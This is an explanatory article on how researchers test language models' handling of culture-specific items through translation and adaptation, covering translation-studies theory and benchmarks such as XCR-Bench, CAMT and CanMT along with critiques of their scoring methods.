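# Translation, recipe adaptation and dialogue substitution as tests of cross-cultural awareness in language models

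## What are culture-specific items, and what does it mean to adapt them?

In research on language models, cross-cultural awareness is the ability to notice what is specific to a culture in a text and to interpret or adapt it for people of another culture. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on a very large amount of it. Researchers usually test this ability by having a model translate terms that belong to one culture, adapt a recipe for another country's cooks, or replace the cultural references in a dialogue. Much of the vocabulary used in these tests comes from translation studies, where scholars developed it for human translators.

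*XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sentences for testing language models, includes the English sentence "We're decorating the house for Halloween this weekend" and versions of it that native annotators wrote for readers elsewhere. In the Chinese version the family decorates for the Lantern Festival, and in the Arabic one for Eid or Ramadan. Bengali has two versions because its speakers live mainly in two countries. The version for the Indian state of West Bengal uses Durga Puja, a Hindu festival, and the one for Bangladesh uses Eid-ul-Fitr, the feast at the end of Ramadan. The culture a text comes from is the source culture, and the culture someone translates or adapts it for is the target culture.

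A translator could use the Chinese name for Halloween, Wanshengjie, which would be accurate but would seem remote to some readers. The translator could also keep the name and explain that on this night children in costume go from door to door asking for sweets. This would teach the reader something about the United States, but the sentence would no longer sound like a remark between neighbours. In all of these versions, the annotators instead chose substitution, which replaces one item with a counterpart and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Substitution is the simplest form of adaptation, which means rewriting a text so that it works for the target culture even where its literal meaning changes. The Chinese version goes a little further by also adding lanterns and festive lights to the decorating.

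The substitutes keep the household preparing for a yearly celebration, but they lose the costumes and sweets and add religion, which plays little part in Halloween for most Americans who celebrate it.

Each version in XCR-Bench exists both in English and in the target language. In within-language adaptation, an annotator rewrites the sentence in English for, say, readers in Bangladesh. In between-language adaptation, the annotator rewrites it in Bengali, adapting and translating at once. The distinction matters because languages and cultures rarely have the same borders. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* that English speakers do not all share one set of interests and norms, while the Nordic countries share much of a culture across several languages.

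### What makes an item culture-specific

A culture-specific item is a word, object, custom or reference that belongs to one culture and lacks an obvious counterpart in another, such as Halloween. Franco Aixelá (1995), in *Specific cultural items and their translation*, ranked these items among the most troublesome problems for translators. Bilingual dictionaries often help little with them. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, explain that these items usually have no literal translation because people outside the group that uses them rarely talk about them, and some cultures don't have them at all.

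Whether an item is culture-specific depends on which two communities are being compared. In *Culture in Translation*, Vermes (2004) calls an item culture-specific when it depends on an assumption that members of one community share and members of another do not. Vermes sets aside the trivial sense in which every word of a language is culture-specific because speakers of other languages don't know it.

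An item's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether it is culture-specific. In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) had models adapt American sitcom dialogue for India. They note that sausage is common in both the United States and Britain but foreign in India. Pizza also came to India from abroad, but they judged it familiar enough there to leave unchanged. In *The translation of culturally specific items*, Dickins (2012) raises the same difficulty with curry, an originally Indian dish that millions of people in Britain now eat for their evening meal. Any list of culture-specific items applies only to a given pair of cultures, and migration and trade will make it out of date.

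### Newmark's categories and Hall's levels

Papers on language models mostly sort culture-specific items into five categories from Peter Newmark, a British translation scholar and author of *A Textbook of Translation* (1988). Kabir and colleagues give examples for these categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Plants, animals, landscape, climate | The khamsin, a seasonal desert wind in Egypt |
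| Material culture | Things people make, including food, clothes and buildings | The shamagh, a checked headdress that men wear in the Gulf |
| Social culture | Work, leisure and communal life | The majlis, a council or sitting room for community discussion in Arab cultures |
| Organisations, customs and ideas | Political, legal, religious and artistic life | The barangay, the smallest administrative division in the Philippines |
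| Gestures and habits | Body language and routine behaviour | The moutza, an offensive hand gesture in Greece |

The categories are loosely defined. Singh and colleagues list Halloween under social culture, whereas Kabir and colleagues place holidays under organisations, customs and ideas. A model's "social culture" scores on two tests may therefore be based on quite different items.

Newmark's scheme sorts items by subject but doesn't show how deep in a culture they lie. To classify items by depth, researchers use a model from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, whose book *Beyond Culture* appeared in 1976. The model divides culture into three levels, often drawn as an iceberg.

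The visible level, above the waterline, consists of things an outsider can observe and name, such as a fish and chips supper or a brass band in XCR-Bench. The semi-visible level, at the waterline, consists of customs, rituals and accepted ways of behaving, such as queueing, saying grace before dinner, and Halloween in the sentence about decorating the house. The invisible level consists of values and assumptions. Kabir and colleagues illustrate it with admiration for a self-made man, the importance of punctuality, and a building whose floor numbers skip from 12 to 14.

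Hall called the levels technical, formal and informal, names that fit how people learn each one. Singh and colleagues, following the translation scholar David Katan, explain that an expert can teach the visible level. People pick up the semi-visible level by trial and error and absorb the invisible level without noticing. The word "visible" can mislead, because plenty of semi-visible culture is in plain sight. Anyone can see a person cross two fingers before an exam, but people have to learn that the gesture is a wish for luck, so XCR-Bench counts it as semi-visible.

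The same word can belong to different cultural categories in different sentences. In one example from Kabir and colleagues, a man wears jeans with a white T-shirt. In another, an employee feels that jeans are appropriate at the office on a Friday because the company has a casual dress norm. They use the pair to show an item moving from Newmark's material culture to social culture. Their labels for Hall's levels also depend on context, and by the same reasoning the jeans are a visible garment in the first sentence and reflect a semi-visible rule in the second. Similarly, the drink hardly matters in "Let's grab a coffee and catch up sometime!" Someone adapting that sentence for a tea-drinking country could change the drink and still get the invitation wrong if people there propose meetings differently.

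Testing a model therefore requires a sentence around each item, not just a list of words and their foreign counterparts. Labelling the items still takes judgement. When two annotators sorted the items of XCR-Bench into the finer elements under Hall's levels, such as rituals, dress or time, their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for such a task, but small differences between levels call for some caution.

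### The translator's choices

Kabir and colleagues count a dozen ways of handling a culture-specific item in Newmark's work, and Singh and colleagues use Eirlys Davies's list of seven. Most of these reduce to five choices, which translators can combine.

A translator can keep a culture-specific item, as English does with "kimono", or keep it and add a short explanation, as in "the Japanese game of Go". The translator can also describe the item in neutral wording instead of naming it, so that a kimono becomes a traditional Japanese robe. In the data of Yao and colleagues, one Chinese rendering of "cannoli", the Italian pastry, means roughly "ricotta cheese rolls". Another option is to replace the item with a counterpart from the target culture, such as a local harvest festival for Thanksgiving. Finally, the translator can omit an item that adds little to its sentence.

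Dickins places such choices on a scale. At one end, the translator borrows the foreign word. Neutral wording and omission are in the middle. At the other end, which Dickins calls cultural transplantation, the translator presents the foreign item as though it were native to the target culture.

Dickins also separates two easily confused kinds of replacement. Sometimes both cultures have the same situation and each has its own phrase for it. People in Sudan and in Britain see travellers off, and "Have a safe journey" can translate the Sudanese formula whatever its literal meaning. In other cases the target culture lacks the thing itself, and the translator has to use an analogy. Qays and Layla are lovers known across the Middle East, and an English text might replace them with Romeo and Juliet, who hold a similar place in English literature. Some cases fall in between. In many Arab countries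 people say a set phrase to someone who has just had a haircut, and that person gives a set reply. English speakers get haircuts too, but have no standard phrase for the occasion.

By this division, replacing Halloween with Eid is an analogy. It is the riskier kind of replacement because it cannot be checked against a shared situation and rests only on a judgement that the two festivals play comparable parts in people's lives.

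### Fidelity, ease and purpose

People have long argued about how far a translator may go along Dickins's line. Singh and colleagues describe how French translators in the seventeenth century updated Greek and Latin texts by cutting vulgar passages and replacing outdated references with modern ones. The results read smoothly and suited the taste of the time, but critics gave them the sexist label *belles infidèles* ("beautiful, unfaithful ones").

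In 1995 the American scholar Lawrence Venuti named the two sides domestication, which fits a text to the target culture, and foreignisation, which keeps its foreignness visible. Venuti favoured foreignisation on ethical grounds, arguing that fluent translation into English erases the values of other cultures. His objection has some force in the Halloween example. A reader in Dhaka who meets an American family decorating for Eid-ul-Fitr reads the sentence easily but learns nothing about Americans, or learns something false.

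Conversely, a reader who stumbles over every other noun will put the book down. In *Reaching a Foreign Audience*, however, Ramière drew on a pilot study of three French films dubbed and subtitled into English to question whether the two poles are a valid framework for culture-specific references.

Skopos theory, which the German linguist Hans Vermeer introduced in 1978, offers a way around the quarrel. Its name comes from the Greek word for purpose. In this theory, a translation is an action that someone commissions for particular readers, and the translator should choose whatever wording serves its purpose in the target culture. In the theory's ranking, purpose comes first, then whether the text makes sense to its readers in their situation, and then its relation to the source. Fidelity still matters, but how much depends on the translation's purpose.

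So the right version of the Halloween sentence depends on the text's purpose and readers. A novel set in Ohio should keep Halloween. A guide for Bangladeshi students moving to the United States should keep it and explain it. A reading exercise for small children in Dhaka might work better with Eid-ul-Fitr. A text's purpose can also rule out adaptation, and Singh and colleagues warn that factual accuracy matters most in legal or medical texts.

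Singh and colleagues, like Kabir and colleagues, appeal to skopos theory, but the theory is awkward to apply in a test. A professional translator works from a brief that states who the readers are and how the translation will be used. Kabir and colleagues told their annotators to preserve each sentence's communicative purpose, but an annotator cannot tell from one sentence about decorating a house whether it comes from the novel or the reading exercise. A model that keeps "Halloween" may have failed to detect the cultural difference, or it may have translated for a different purpose.

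### Common ground and aboutness

Culture-specific items draw on a shared body of knowledge that people in a culture can talk about and expect each other to have. Hershcovich and colleagues call this common ground. It is one of four dimensions along which they compare cultures; the others are linguistic form and style, aboutness, and values.

Common ground includes the concepts people use to divide up the world. The Danish word *kop* can refer to what English calls a cup or a mug, and a translator can't tell which without seeing the object. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a dataset for which native speakers from several non-Western cultures chose the concepts. In a sample of those concepts, about a quarter had no match in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

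It also includes the everyday knowledge that people reason with. One of their examples, from an English test of common sense, is that Finley has four children and Colt has none, so Finley is more likely to go trick-or-treating. Even with every word translated, a reader who has never heard of the custom can't draw that conclusion. If a model fails the translated question, the failure may reflect missing knowledge of American holidays rather than poor reasoning.

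A sentence can depend almost entirely on common ground. Hershcovich and colleagues repeat an example from Denis Peskov and colleagues, "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE". A German reader sees a former chancellor eating a doughnut on a high-speed train. For readers elsewhere, a translator can explain the references, which spoils the joke, or replace them. A British version might have Theresa May eating a doughnut from Greggs on the train to Edinburgh, which keeps the comedy but changes the facts.

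Aboutness is what people in a culture care to convey. Beer reviews are standard material for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Hershcovich and colleagues observe that such reviews mean little where nobody drinks beer and may offend where religion forbids alcohol. Translating the reviews well would not help, nor would replacing beer with tea unless people there review tea.

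Substitution cannot capture this kind of difference because it starts from something a member of the source culture chose to say. All the versions of the Halloween sentence are about decorating a house at the weekend. The exercise does not test whether a family in Dhaka or Riyadh would have mentioned its decorations at all, or would have talked about the cooking or the guests instead.

### The complaint about existing tests

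Kabir and colleagues argue that tests of cross-cultural awareness have remained too narrow because most rely on machine translation or on isolated substitutions in dialogue and recipes. They attribute this mainly to the expense of making the realistic item pairs that a better test needs. Each pair consists of a culture-specific item and a human-approved counterpart in another culture, both in a sentence.

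The researchers who make this complaint offer their own benchmark as the remedy, but others agree with part of it. Yao and colleagues, whose translation test is among those criticized, also wrote that earlier collections were small and covered only a few languages and subjects because they needed costly human annotation.

"Isolated" is harder to defend as a description of the dialogue work. Singh and colleagues chose conversations of up to 15 turns because standalone sentences, which make up XCR-Bench, give too little context. They stayed within English to see how a model handles culture without the added difficulty of translation, and did not give cost as their reason.

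## What does translating culture-specific items measure?

CAMT (Cultural-Aware Machine Translation) is a collection of English sentences paired with translations, in which culture-specific items are labelled. Yao and colleagues published it in November 2024, after a first version appeared in 2023 as *Benchmarking LLM-based Machine Translation on Cultural Awareness*. A researcher has a system translate the sentences, then scores how it translated the labelled items separately from the overall quality of each sentence.

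Yao and colleagues start with items for a practical reason. They write that culture is abstract and hard to pick out of running text directly. Single items are easier to find because Newmark had already sorted them into categories and Wikipedia has pages on many of them, often in several languages.

### From Wikipedia to a list of items

Yao and colleagues first collected sentences that already existed in two languages. For English and Chinese, they used articles that Wikipedia editors had translated with the site's own tool, which produces a machine translation for the editor to correct. For French, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, they reused public collections of paired sentences.

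A program then matched phrases in the English sentences to Wikipedia entries, a step called entity linking. A second program sorted the entries by subject. The team had manually assigned 18 of Wikipedia's subject categories to Newmark's headings. Food, architecture and transport count as material culture, for example, and sport and entertainment as social culture. No Wikipedia category fitted gestures and habits, so they dropped that heading. Finally, they looked up each item in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and removed sentences whose items had no country of origin listed there.

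One of the surviving sentences describes Shanghai fried pork chops as a modification of Wiener schnitzel, a breaded veal cutlet. The sentence's entry includes the schnitzel's category (food and drink), its country (Austria), a Chinese translation meaning "Viennese fried steak", short descriptions in both languages and a longer explanation. Collecting this information automatically saves annotators a lot of time.

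The filter also shapes what the collection contains. An item needs a Wikipedia page and a country, so things with proper names pass easily. The examples in the mapping table include the Summer Palace in Beijing and cotoletta, an Italian breaded cutlet, but also a Japanese motorway, the Dutch football club RKC Waalwijk and an American theological seminary. Knowing how to write RKC Waalwijk in Chinese is a real difficulty for a translator, but it has little to do with the shared assumptions in Vermes's definition. The filter would also remove a custom such as queueing, because it has no single country of origin to record.

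The records of origin can also be wrong. The mapping table lists the Netherlands as the country for kapok, a tropical tree. Items from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries are the most common, because the team ran the entity linking on the English side. They point out that the linking program also works in other languages, so a later version could correct this imbalance.

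The finished collection has 6,948 sentences and 6,983 distinct items in six language pairs, each made up of English and one other language. Only 3,029 of the items have a translation in Wikidata, and coverage varies greatly by language.

| English paired with | Items, counting repeats | With a translation on record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 794 | 730 | 92% |
| French | 2,213 | 1,130 | 51% |
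| Spanish | 1,652 | 817 | 49% |
| Hindi | 1,127 | 168 | 15% |
| Tamil | 695 | 118 | 17% |
| Telugu | 695 | 66 | 9% |

The Telugu item count may be a copying error. It is the same as the Tamil count and smaller than the number of Telugu sentences, 754, although every sentence should contain at least one item. In any case, only 66 Telugu items have translations, so they give little evidence of how well a system handles Telugu. Yao and colleagues expect untranslated items to be even more common in ordinary text, because many things that exist in only one culture never appear in a bilingual collection.

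### Scoring an item by its spelling

Exact matching, the usual way of checking a translated term, gives no credit for a near miss. Yao and colleagues replaced it with a looser measure that they named CSI-Match, where CSI stands for culture-specific item. A program compares every translation listed for the item with every stretch of words in the system's output and keeps the closest match. Closeness depends on the number of edits, meaning single characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The score for a pair of strings is

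100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer string),

so that identical strings score 100.

Suppose the listed translation is "adzuki bean" and a system writes "red bean", a common English name for the same thing. Turning "adzuki" into "red" takes six edits, and the longer phrase has eleven characters, counting the space. The score is therefore 100 × (1 − 6/11), or about 45, even though most readers would accept the translation. If Wikidata also listed "red bean", the score would be 100, because only the best match counts.

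A bad translation can also score well. Google Translate and ChatGPT translated "Wiener schnitzel" in the Shanghai sentence as "Viennese fried pork chop". Yao and colleagues count this as an error that misleads Chinese readers and muddles the sentence, which contrasts pork chops with steak. But the Chinese phrase differs from the recorded translation by one character in six, so its CSI-Match is about 83.

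An average CSI-Match of 60 measures how closely the best-matching stretches of a system's output resemble the listed translations, not the percentage of items the system got right. The measure is more useful for comparing two systems on the same items than for judging one system alone. It can only score items that have a listed translation, which excludes more than half of the collection.

### Scoring an item by how clear it is

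Yao and colleagues measured what they call pragmatic translation quality with PTA, the share of cases in which a model judge, GPT-4o, finds the system's rendering of an item easier to understand than the reference rendering. The judge receives the English sentence, the system's translation and the reference translation from the collection, with the two translations in random order. For Chinese, the researchers instructed it to assume that it is a native speaker and to choose the translation in which the item is more understandable, ignoring the length and quality of the rest of the sentence. It can also answer that the two renderings are the same.

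This method works for items that have no established translation to compare against. Separate evidence is needed to show how closely the judge's choices agree with those of real readers.

PTA does not count ties as wins, so a system that reproduced every reference word for word would score zero. A PTA of 20 therefore does not mean that the other 80 percent of the renderings were unclear, since some may have been identical to the reference.

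The instructions also don't cover whether a rendering is correct. "Viennese fried pork chop," for example, is easy to understand, but that doesn't make it correct. CSI-Match partly checks accuracy for items that have a listed translation, but for other items the automatic scoring can't distinguish a clear, accurate rendering from a clear, mistaken one.

References vary in quality too. One English sentence compares an Irish breakfast roll to a breakfast burrito, but the Chinese reference, which comes from running text, says only that the roll is made in a similar way "to this". Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, translated the burrito as a "breakfast shell". GPT-4o and a human annotator preferred this translation to the reference, presumably because even a poor name is more informative than a pronoun.

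### Supplying the right word

Yao and colleagues tested two translation systems, Meta's NLLB and the commercial Google Translate, and two general language models, Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version) and GPT-3.5. In one experiment, they replaced each culture-specific item in the English sentence with its dictionary translation before NLLB translated the rest. The next table gives the CSI-Match scores for translation out of English.

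| Into | NLLB | NLLB with dictionary terms | GPT-3.5 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 53.1 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| French | 77.7 | 92.6 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Hindi | 73.9 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| Tamil | 64.4 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Telugu | 80.6 | 89.8 | 69.3 | 81.6 |

A fairly small translation program given a dictionary scored higher than GPT-3.5 and Google Translate in all six languages. This is unsurprising because the dictionary terms and the reference translations used in CSI-Match seem to come from the same Wikidata entries, so a system does well if it uses the supplied term in its output.

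A model can score well on CSI-Match while translating the rest of the sentence badly. With the dictionary terms listed ahead of the sentence, Llama 2's CSI-Match for Tamil rose from 44.0 to 88.9, the highest Tamil score of any system. Its BLEU score, which measures how much the whole sentence's wording overlaps with the reference, was 1.2 out of 100, compared with 26.9 for Google Translate. Llama 2 had copied the terms into sentences that otherwise barely resembled the reference.

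NLLB's translations did not get worse in this way. When the team replaced the items, its English-Chinese BLEU score barely changed, from 23.2 to 23.9. Its CSI-Match rose by more than 25 points, but its PTA rose only from 17.1 to 20.5, so having the correct term did little to make NLLB's renderings clearer than the references.

Part of that gap comes from the way PTA works. If the dictionary term is also the one in the reference, NLLB can at best tie, which adds nothing to its PTA. The score would therefore stay the same even if a rendering went from unintelligible to as good as the reference. The dictionary result is good evidence that supplying correct terms does not necessarily produce renderings that readers find clearer than the existing ones. It is weaker evidence that the terms did not help readers at all. Comparing the number of ties before and after the dictionary terms were added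 would help to settle that.

Still, there is reason to expect a limited gain. An established translation may be a transliteration, which spells out the sound of a foreign word in another script, or a literal translation that is no clearer than the original. It is correct in the sense that people who know the item use it, but someone who has never come across the item may also need an explanation.

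### Supplying an explanation

With GPT-3.5, Yao and colleagues could change the instructions instead of the sentence. They compared a plain request to translate with prompts that supplied a dictionary translation of the item or its description from Wikipedia. They also tried having the model explain the item in its own words and then use that explanation to translate the sentence. On items without an established translation, an explanation raised PTA from 31.7 to 41.3.

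Polenta, one of their examples, helps show why. A reader who has never eaten it can't work out what it is from its sound spelled out in Chinese characters. A translator who knows that polenta is a dish of boiled cornmeal can write something like "cornmeal porridge", which almost anyone will understand. Readers often need a description like this, and the explanation gives the translator the material for it.

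They report the outputs in more detail for milk toast, an American breakfast dish of toast in warm milk, usually with sugar and butter, for which they found no existing Chinese translation. Given the plain request, GPT-3.5 wrote only "toast", which lost to the reference. Given the Wikipedia description, it wrote a literal "milk toast", which matched the reference and so tied. After explaining the dish in its own words, it wrote "toasted bread soaked in milk", which won. A human annotator gave the same three verdicts as GPT-4o.

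GPT-3.5 evidently had the necessary facts about milk toast but did not use them until the researchers made it explain the dish. A low PTA can therefore reflect how a model translates as well as gaps in its knowledge. Even with explanations, GPT-3.5 beat the reference in fewer than half of cases.

A human annotator also labelled the method each system used for each item. GPT-3.5 and Google Translate, which had the higher PTA scores, used description and substitution considerably more often than Llama 2 and NLLB. Llama 2 used them more often than NLLB but also made more outright mistakes. In human rankings of the outputs, description beat every other method more than half of the time, and substitution beat every method except description. Literal translation did better than transliteration, and leaving the English word unchanged did about as well as either.

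So a system improves its PTA mainly by moving away from the foreign term, which is the habit Venuti objected to in translators. That may be right for a menu but would be less helpful on a museum label, where visitors may want to learn what the item is called.

*YRC-Bench* (2026), a newer test of translation from and into classical Chinese, rewards the opposite choice. Its Cultural Retention Rate measures how often a model keeps the foreign term instead of falling back on a generic description, so a translation like "toasted bread soaked in milk" would count as a failure. It also tests whether a model given only a description, such as a statement of an office's function, can recover the precise classical title. A model could rank high on PTA and low on YRC-Bench without being better or worse at noticing cultural differences, because the two tests are based on different purposes for the translation.

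### Knowing what things are called

Much of what CSI-Match measures is closer to general knowledge than to cultural judgement. ChatGPT once translated the film title *A Few Good Men* as the Chinese title of *Top Gun*. A system can avoid that mistake by knowing the film's Chinese title, without understanding how Chinese and American audiences differ.

Cultural insight is often not enough to translate a culture-specific item correctly, because the translator has to know the established translation. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), which describes an entry to a competition on translating names, notes that the Korean title of *Night at the Museum* means "The Museum Is Alive". A literal translation would be easy to understand but wrong. Whoever chose the Korean title was adapting the film for a new audience, but a translation system that uses it today is only recalling that choice.

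Looking names up is an obvious remedy. In *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024) created a test by hand from texts containing names that may carry cultural nuances. They also built a system that retrieves information about each name from a multilingual database before translating. The system beat NLLB by 129 percent and GPT-4 by 62 percent in relative terms. As in the dictionary experiment, outside information made up for what the translation system lacked.

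The CHILL system gave its language model labels and descriptions retrieved from Wikidata, but this alone did not guarantee a correct translation. As with milk toast, a model can have the information and still not use it.

Yao and colleagues found that, when translating into French and Spanish, most systems did best on items from the target culture. This is what one might expect, since a French dish in an English sentence already has a French name and the system only has to restore it. But when the target language was Chinese, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, NLLB did no better on items from the target culture than on items from English-speaking countries. The comparison splits each language's items into three groups by origin, which leaves very few in each group for Tamil and Telugu.

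### Newer models on the same sentences

Researchers have since run newer models on the CAMT sentences, but with other measures. In *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models that work through a problem at length before answering (reasoning models), including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They scored whole sentences with BLEU and two programs that estimate translation quality, COMET and BLEURT. From English into Chinese, o1 scored 82.6 on COMET and DeepSeek-R1 about the same, compared with 76.6 for GPT-4o.

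The size of that advantage is doubtful, because GPT-4o's results look too low. It scored below the older GPT-3.5 on COMET in four of the six directions out of English. On ordinary sentences translated from English into German, it was 15 points behind. A fault in the set-up or answer format seems a more likely cause than much worse translations. Chen and colleagues also found encouraging individual cases in which the reasoning models worked out the proper local terms before translating, but they did not count how often this happened.

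Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, used all 6,948 CAMT sentences as one of eight test sets to find out whether models translate better when they can reason for longer. For general-purpose models such as Alibaba's Qwen-3, a little reasoning helped slightly, and more made almost no further difference. This result is an average over literary, biomedical and other texts as well as CAMT, and the scores are again for whole sentences.

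Such scores are a poor measure of how well culture-specific items are translated. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) explains that a translation can keep most of its overlap with the reference even when a culturally loaded phrase is translated too literally, too blandly or with too much read into it. Omissions tend to lower the score because content is missing, but these other errors often leave it high. The scores can also fail to reflect improvements. In NLLB's dictionary experiment, English-Chinese CSI-Match rose by half while BLEU hardly changed.

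Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues computed CSI-Match or PTA, so the item-level results still describe NLLB, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate as they were in 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger and can probably recognize far more names. It is harder to guess whether they are also more likely to explain an unfamiliar item to the reader, because a model's default way of translating need not change as its knowledge grows.

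Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their test omits style and slang, and they leave information that runs through a longer passage for later work. The choice of source text narrows the test further. An encyclopedia will explain what cannoli are, but it rarely shows someone declining food out of politeness. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) class CAMT as a test of words and phrases, and object that its sentences are largely informational and too similar in structure and function.

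## Do novels, advertisements and social media posts make a better translation test?

Novelists, advertisers and people posting on social media explain less than encyclopedia writers, because they expect their readers to share their background. A New York cheese shop can head its Valentine's Day email "Will you brie mine?" and trust its customers to hear "be mine". A translator has to notice the joke before deciding what to do with it. When Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Cheese?*, gave seven language models this email to translate, the models often rendered the line as "be my cheese", which is grammatical but loses both the pun and the flirtation.

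Yuan and colleagues object to CAMT's uniform sentences and took their own from novels. Their test, CanMT, appeared in April 2026 and draws on *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina*, Yasunari Kawabata's *The Old Capital* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. They matched sentences with professional translations, used language models to pick out the culture-specific items, and asked human annotators to remove badly matched pairs. This left 1,470 sentences in 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Half of the directions do not involve English, whereas every language pair in CAMT includes it.

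A model judge scores each translation from 1 to 7 on five dimensions:

- Contextual accuracy: does the item mean what the author intended?
- Cultural adaptation: will the new readers understand the item without confusion or offence?
- Functional equivalence: does the sentence do the same job, such as criticising or persuading?
- Fidelity: does the translation keep the literal content?
- Naturalness: does it read like something a native speaker wrote?

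The overall score is the plain average of the five. Grok 4.1 scored highest at 5.18, followed by GPT-4 at 5.14. Google Translate scored 4.50 and NLLB 3.10. Larger models did better within the same family. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 4.10 at 7 billion parameters and 4.91 at 72 billion. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by 0.09 to 0.18, mostly in fidelity and least in naturalness.

The ranking of the top models is not very stable. When the team repeated the test with the models' randomness set to zero, GPT-4o rose from 4.96 to 5.11 and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Grok. Gaps of about 0.1 between strong models therefore mean little.

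### Names are easier than figures of speech

Van Doren and colleagues published their test in February 2026. They adapted five marketing emails used in real campaigns from 2012 to 2020, to ensure that people, not chatbots, had written the originals. Each model translated the emails into 15 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Swahili. Five native speakers of each language, all living in the target country, scored the translations from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (nearly perfect). They rated each email as a whole and 25 phrases within the emails.

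| What the raters scored | Number | Example | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole emails | 5 | The cheese shop's Valentine's Day offer | 1.68 |
| Holidays | 4 | Labor Day | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | Koozies (foam sleeves for drinks cans) | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | The cat's pajamas | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | Will you brie mine? | 1.45 |

The phrase scores leave out cases where a model kept the English words, so the score of 1.65 for idioms covers only those the models tried to translate. Models kept the English words most often with idioms.

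GPT-5 had the best average for whole emails, 2.10, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 with 1.84. On the raters' scale, a 2 means the text has small flaws but a company could use it without embarrassment. Aya Expanse 8B, a small open model from Cohere, averaged 1.09 and scored below 0.2 in both Swahili and Urdu.

Raters scored the emails lower for overall quality (1.68) than for suitability to the audience (2.02), style (1.90) or content (1.79). Perhaps one failed joke in a subject line spoils an otherwise acceptable email, an effect that a test scoring items one at a time would miss.

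The high score for holidays is less impressive than it looks because one of the four phrases is New Year's Eve and another is "NYE2026", a discount code that customers have to type exactly as it stands. The cultural concepts include "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which hardly depend on assumptions that only Americans share. The averages for puns and idioms are also based on only four phrases each. Van Doren and colleagues found that scores varied more between phrases than between raters, and that idioms and puns did not differ significantly.

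CanMT gives a similar ranking with many more items. It replaces Newmark's gestures and habits with a category called language symbols, which covers idioms, proverbs, slang and wordplay. Translations of these averaged 4.39 for contextual accuracy, the lowest of any category, while geographical and ecological items averaged 5.03. The Yangtze River, for example, has a settled English name that a model only has to recall. In another sentence, the narrator remembers a father saying the child was past saving, using a Chinese idiom that literally means no medicine can help. One model translated this as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said", which gets both the idiom and the parent wrong.

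Encyclopedia articles contain few phrases like these, so novels and advertisements add something that CAMT lacks. The extra difficulty may not be cultural, though. The cheese pun depends on the sound of English, so a British reader gets it as easily as an American does, but may still wonder why an American shop is celebrating Labor Day at the end of the summer. In Hershcovich and colleagues' terms, puns belong largely to linguistic form and holidays to common ground. A model can fail at linguistic form and still be quite good at common ground.

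### Recognising a translation and using it

A model might translate an item badly because it doesn't know the item. To check this, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a multiple-choice question about each item, with one suitable translation and three that would seriously mislead a reader. Seven open models answered the questions and translated the sentences, and they translated better when they had answered every question about a sentence correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on those sentences and 4.52 on the others.

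Even so, in a noticeable share of cases the model chose the right answer but its translation scored poorly. Yuan and colleagues call this the knowledge-application gap. One Chinese sentence describes women as stubborn, using a word whose two characters mean "heart" and "eye". Given four options, the model correctly picked "stubbornness", but it translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed".

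The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it appears. A model that guesses will pick the right option a quarter of the time, and recognising a good translation among bad ones is easier than producing one. Some of the items counted as known were therefore only guessed or recognised.

Yuan and colleagues then tried a two-step remedy. A model first listed the culture-specific items in a sentence, explained them and suggested translations, then translated the sentence using these notes. On items the models had recognised, contextual accuracy rose from 4.89 to 5.21 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.77 to 5.01 for Qwen2.5-14B. This fits the earlier result with milk toast. But Llama-3-8B gained nothing, and its cultural adaptation score fell from 4.44 to 4.30. Presumably the notes help only when a model is good enough to write useful ones.

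### Telling the model what the translation is for

Most tests leave out the translator's brief. Van Doren and colleagues gave a short one. They asked for each email to be translated for use in a named country, and told raters to imagine receiving it in their own inbox. A rater who knows that a text is meant to sell cheese has a reason to prefer a new pun to an accurate explanation of the original one.

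CanMT shows how much difference such an instruction can make. Yuan and colleagues compared a plain request to translate with two strategies from Newmark: semantic translation, which stays close to the author's wording and structure, and communicative translation, which puts the reader first and allows rewording. They tested 11 models, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 set-ups.

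The communicative instruction raised naturalness in 11 of the 12 and lowered fidelity in 10. GPT-4o gained 0.33 in naturalness and lost 0.16 in fidelity. The overall score averages the two, so most of this trade-off doesn't show in it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on all five dimensions, but its loss in naturalness came entirely from Chinese-to-Russian translation, where the score dropped by one point.

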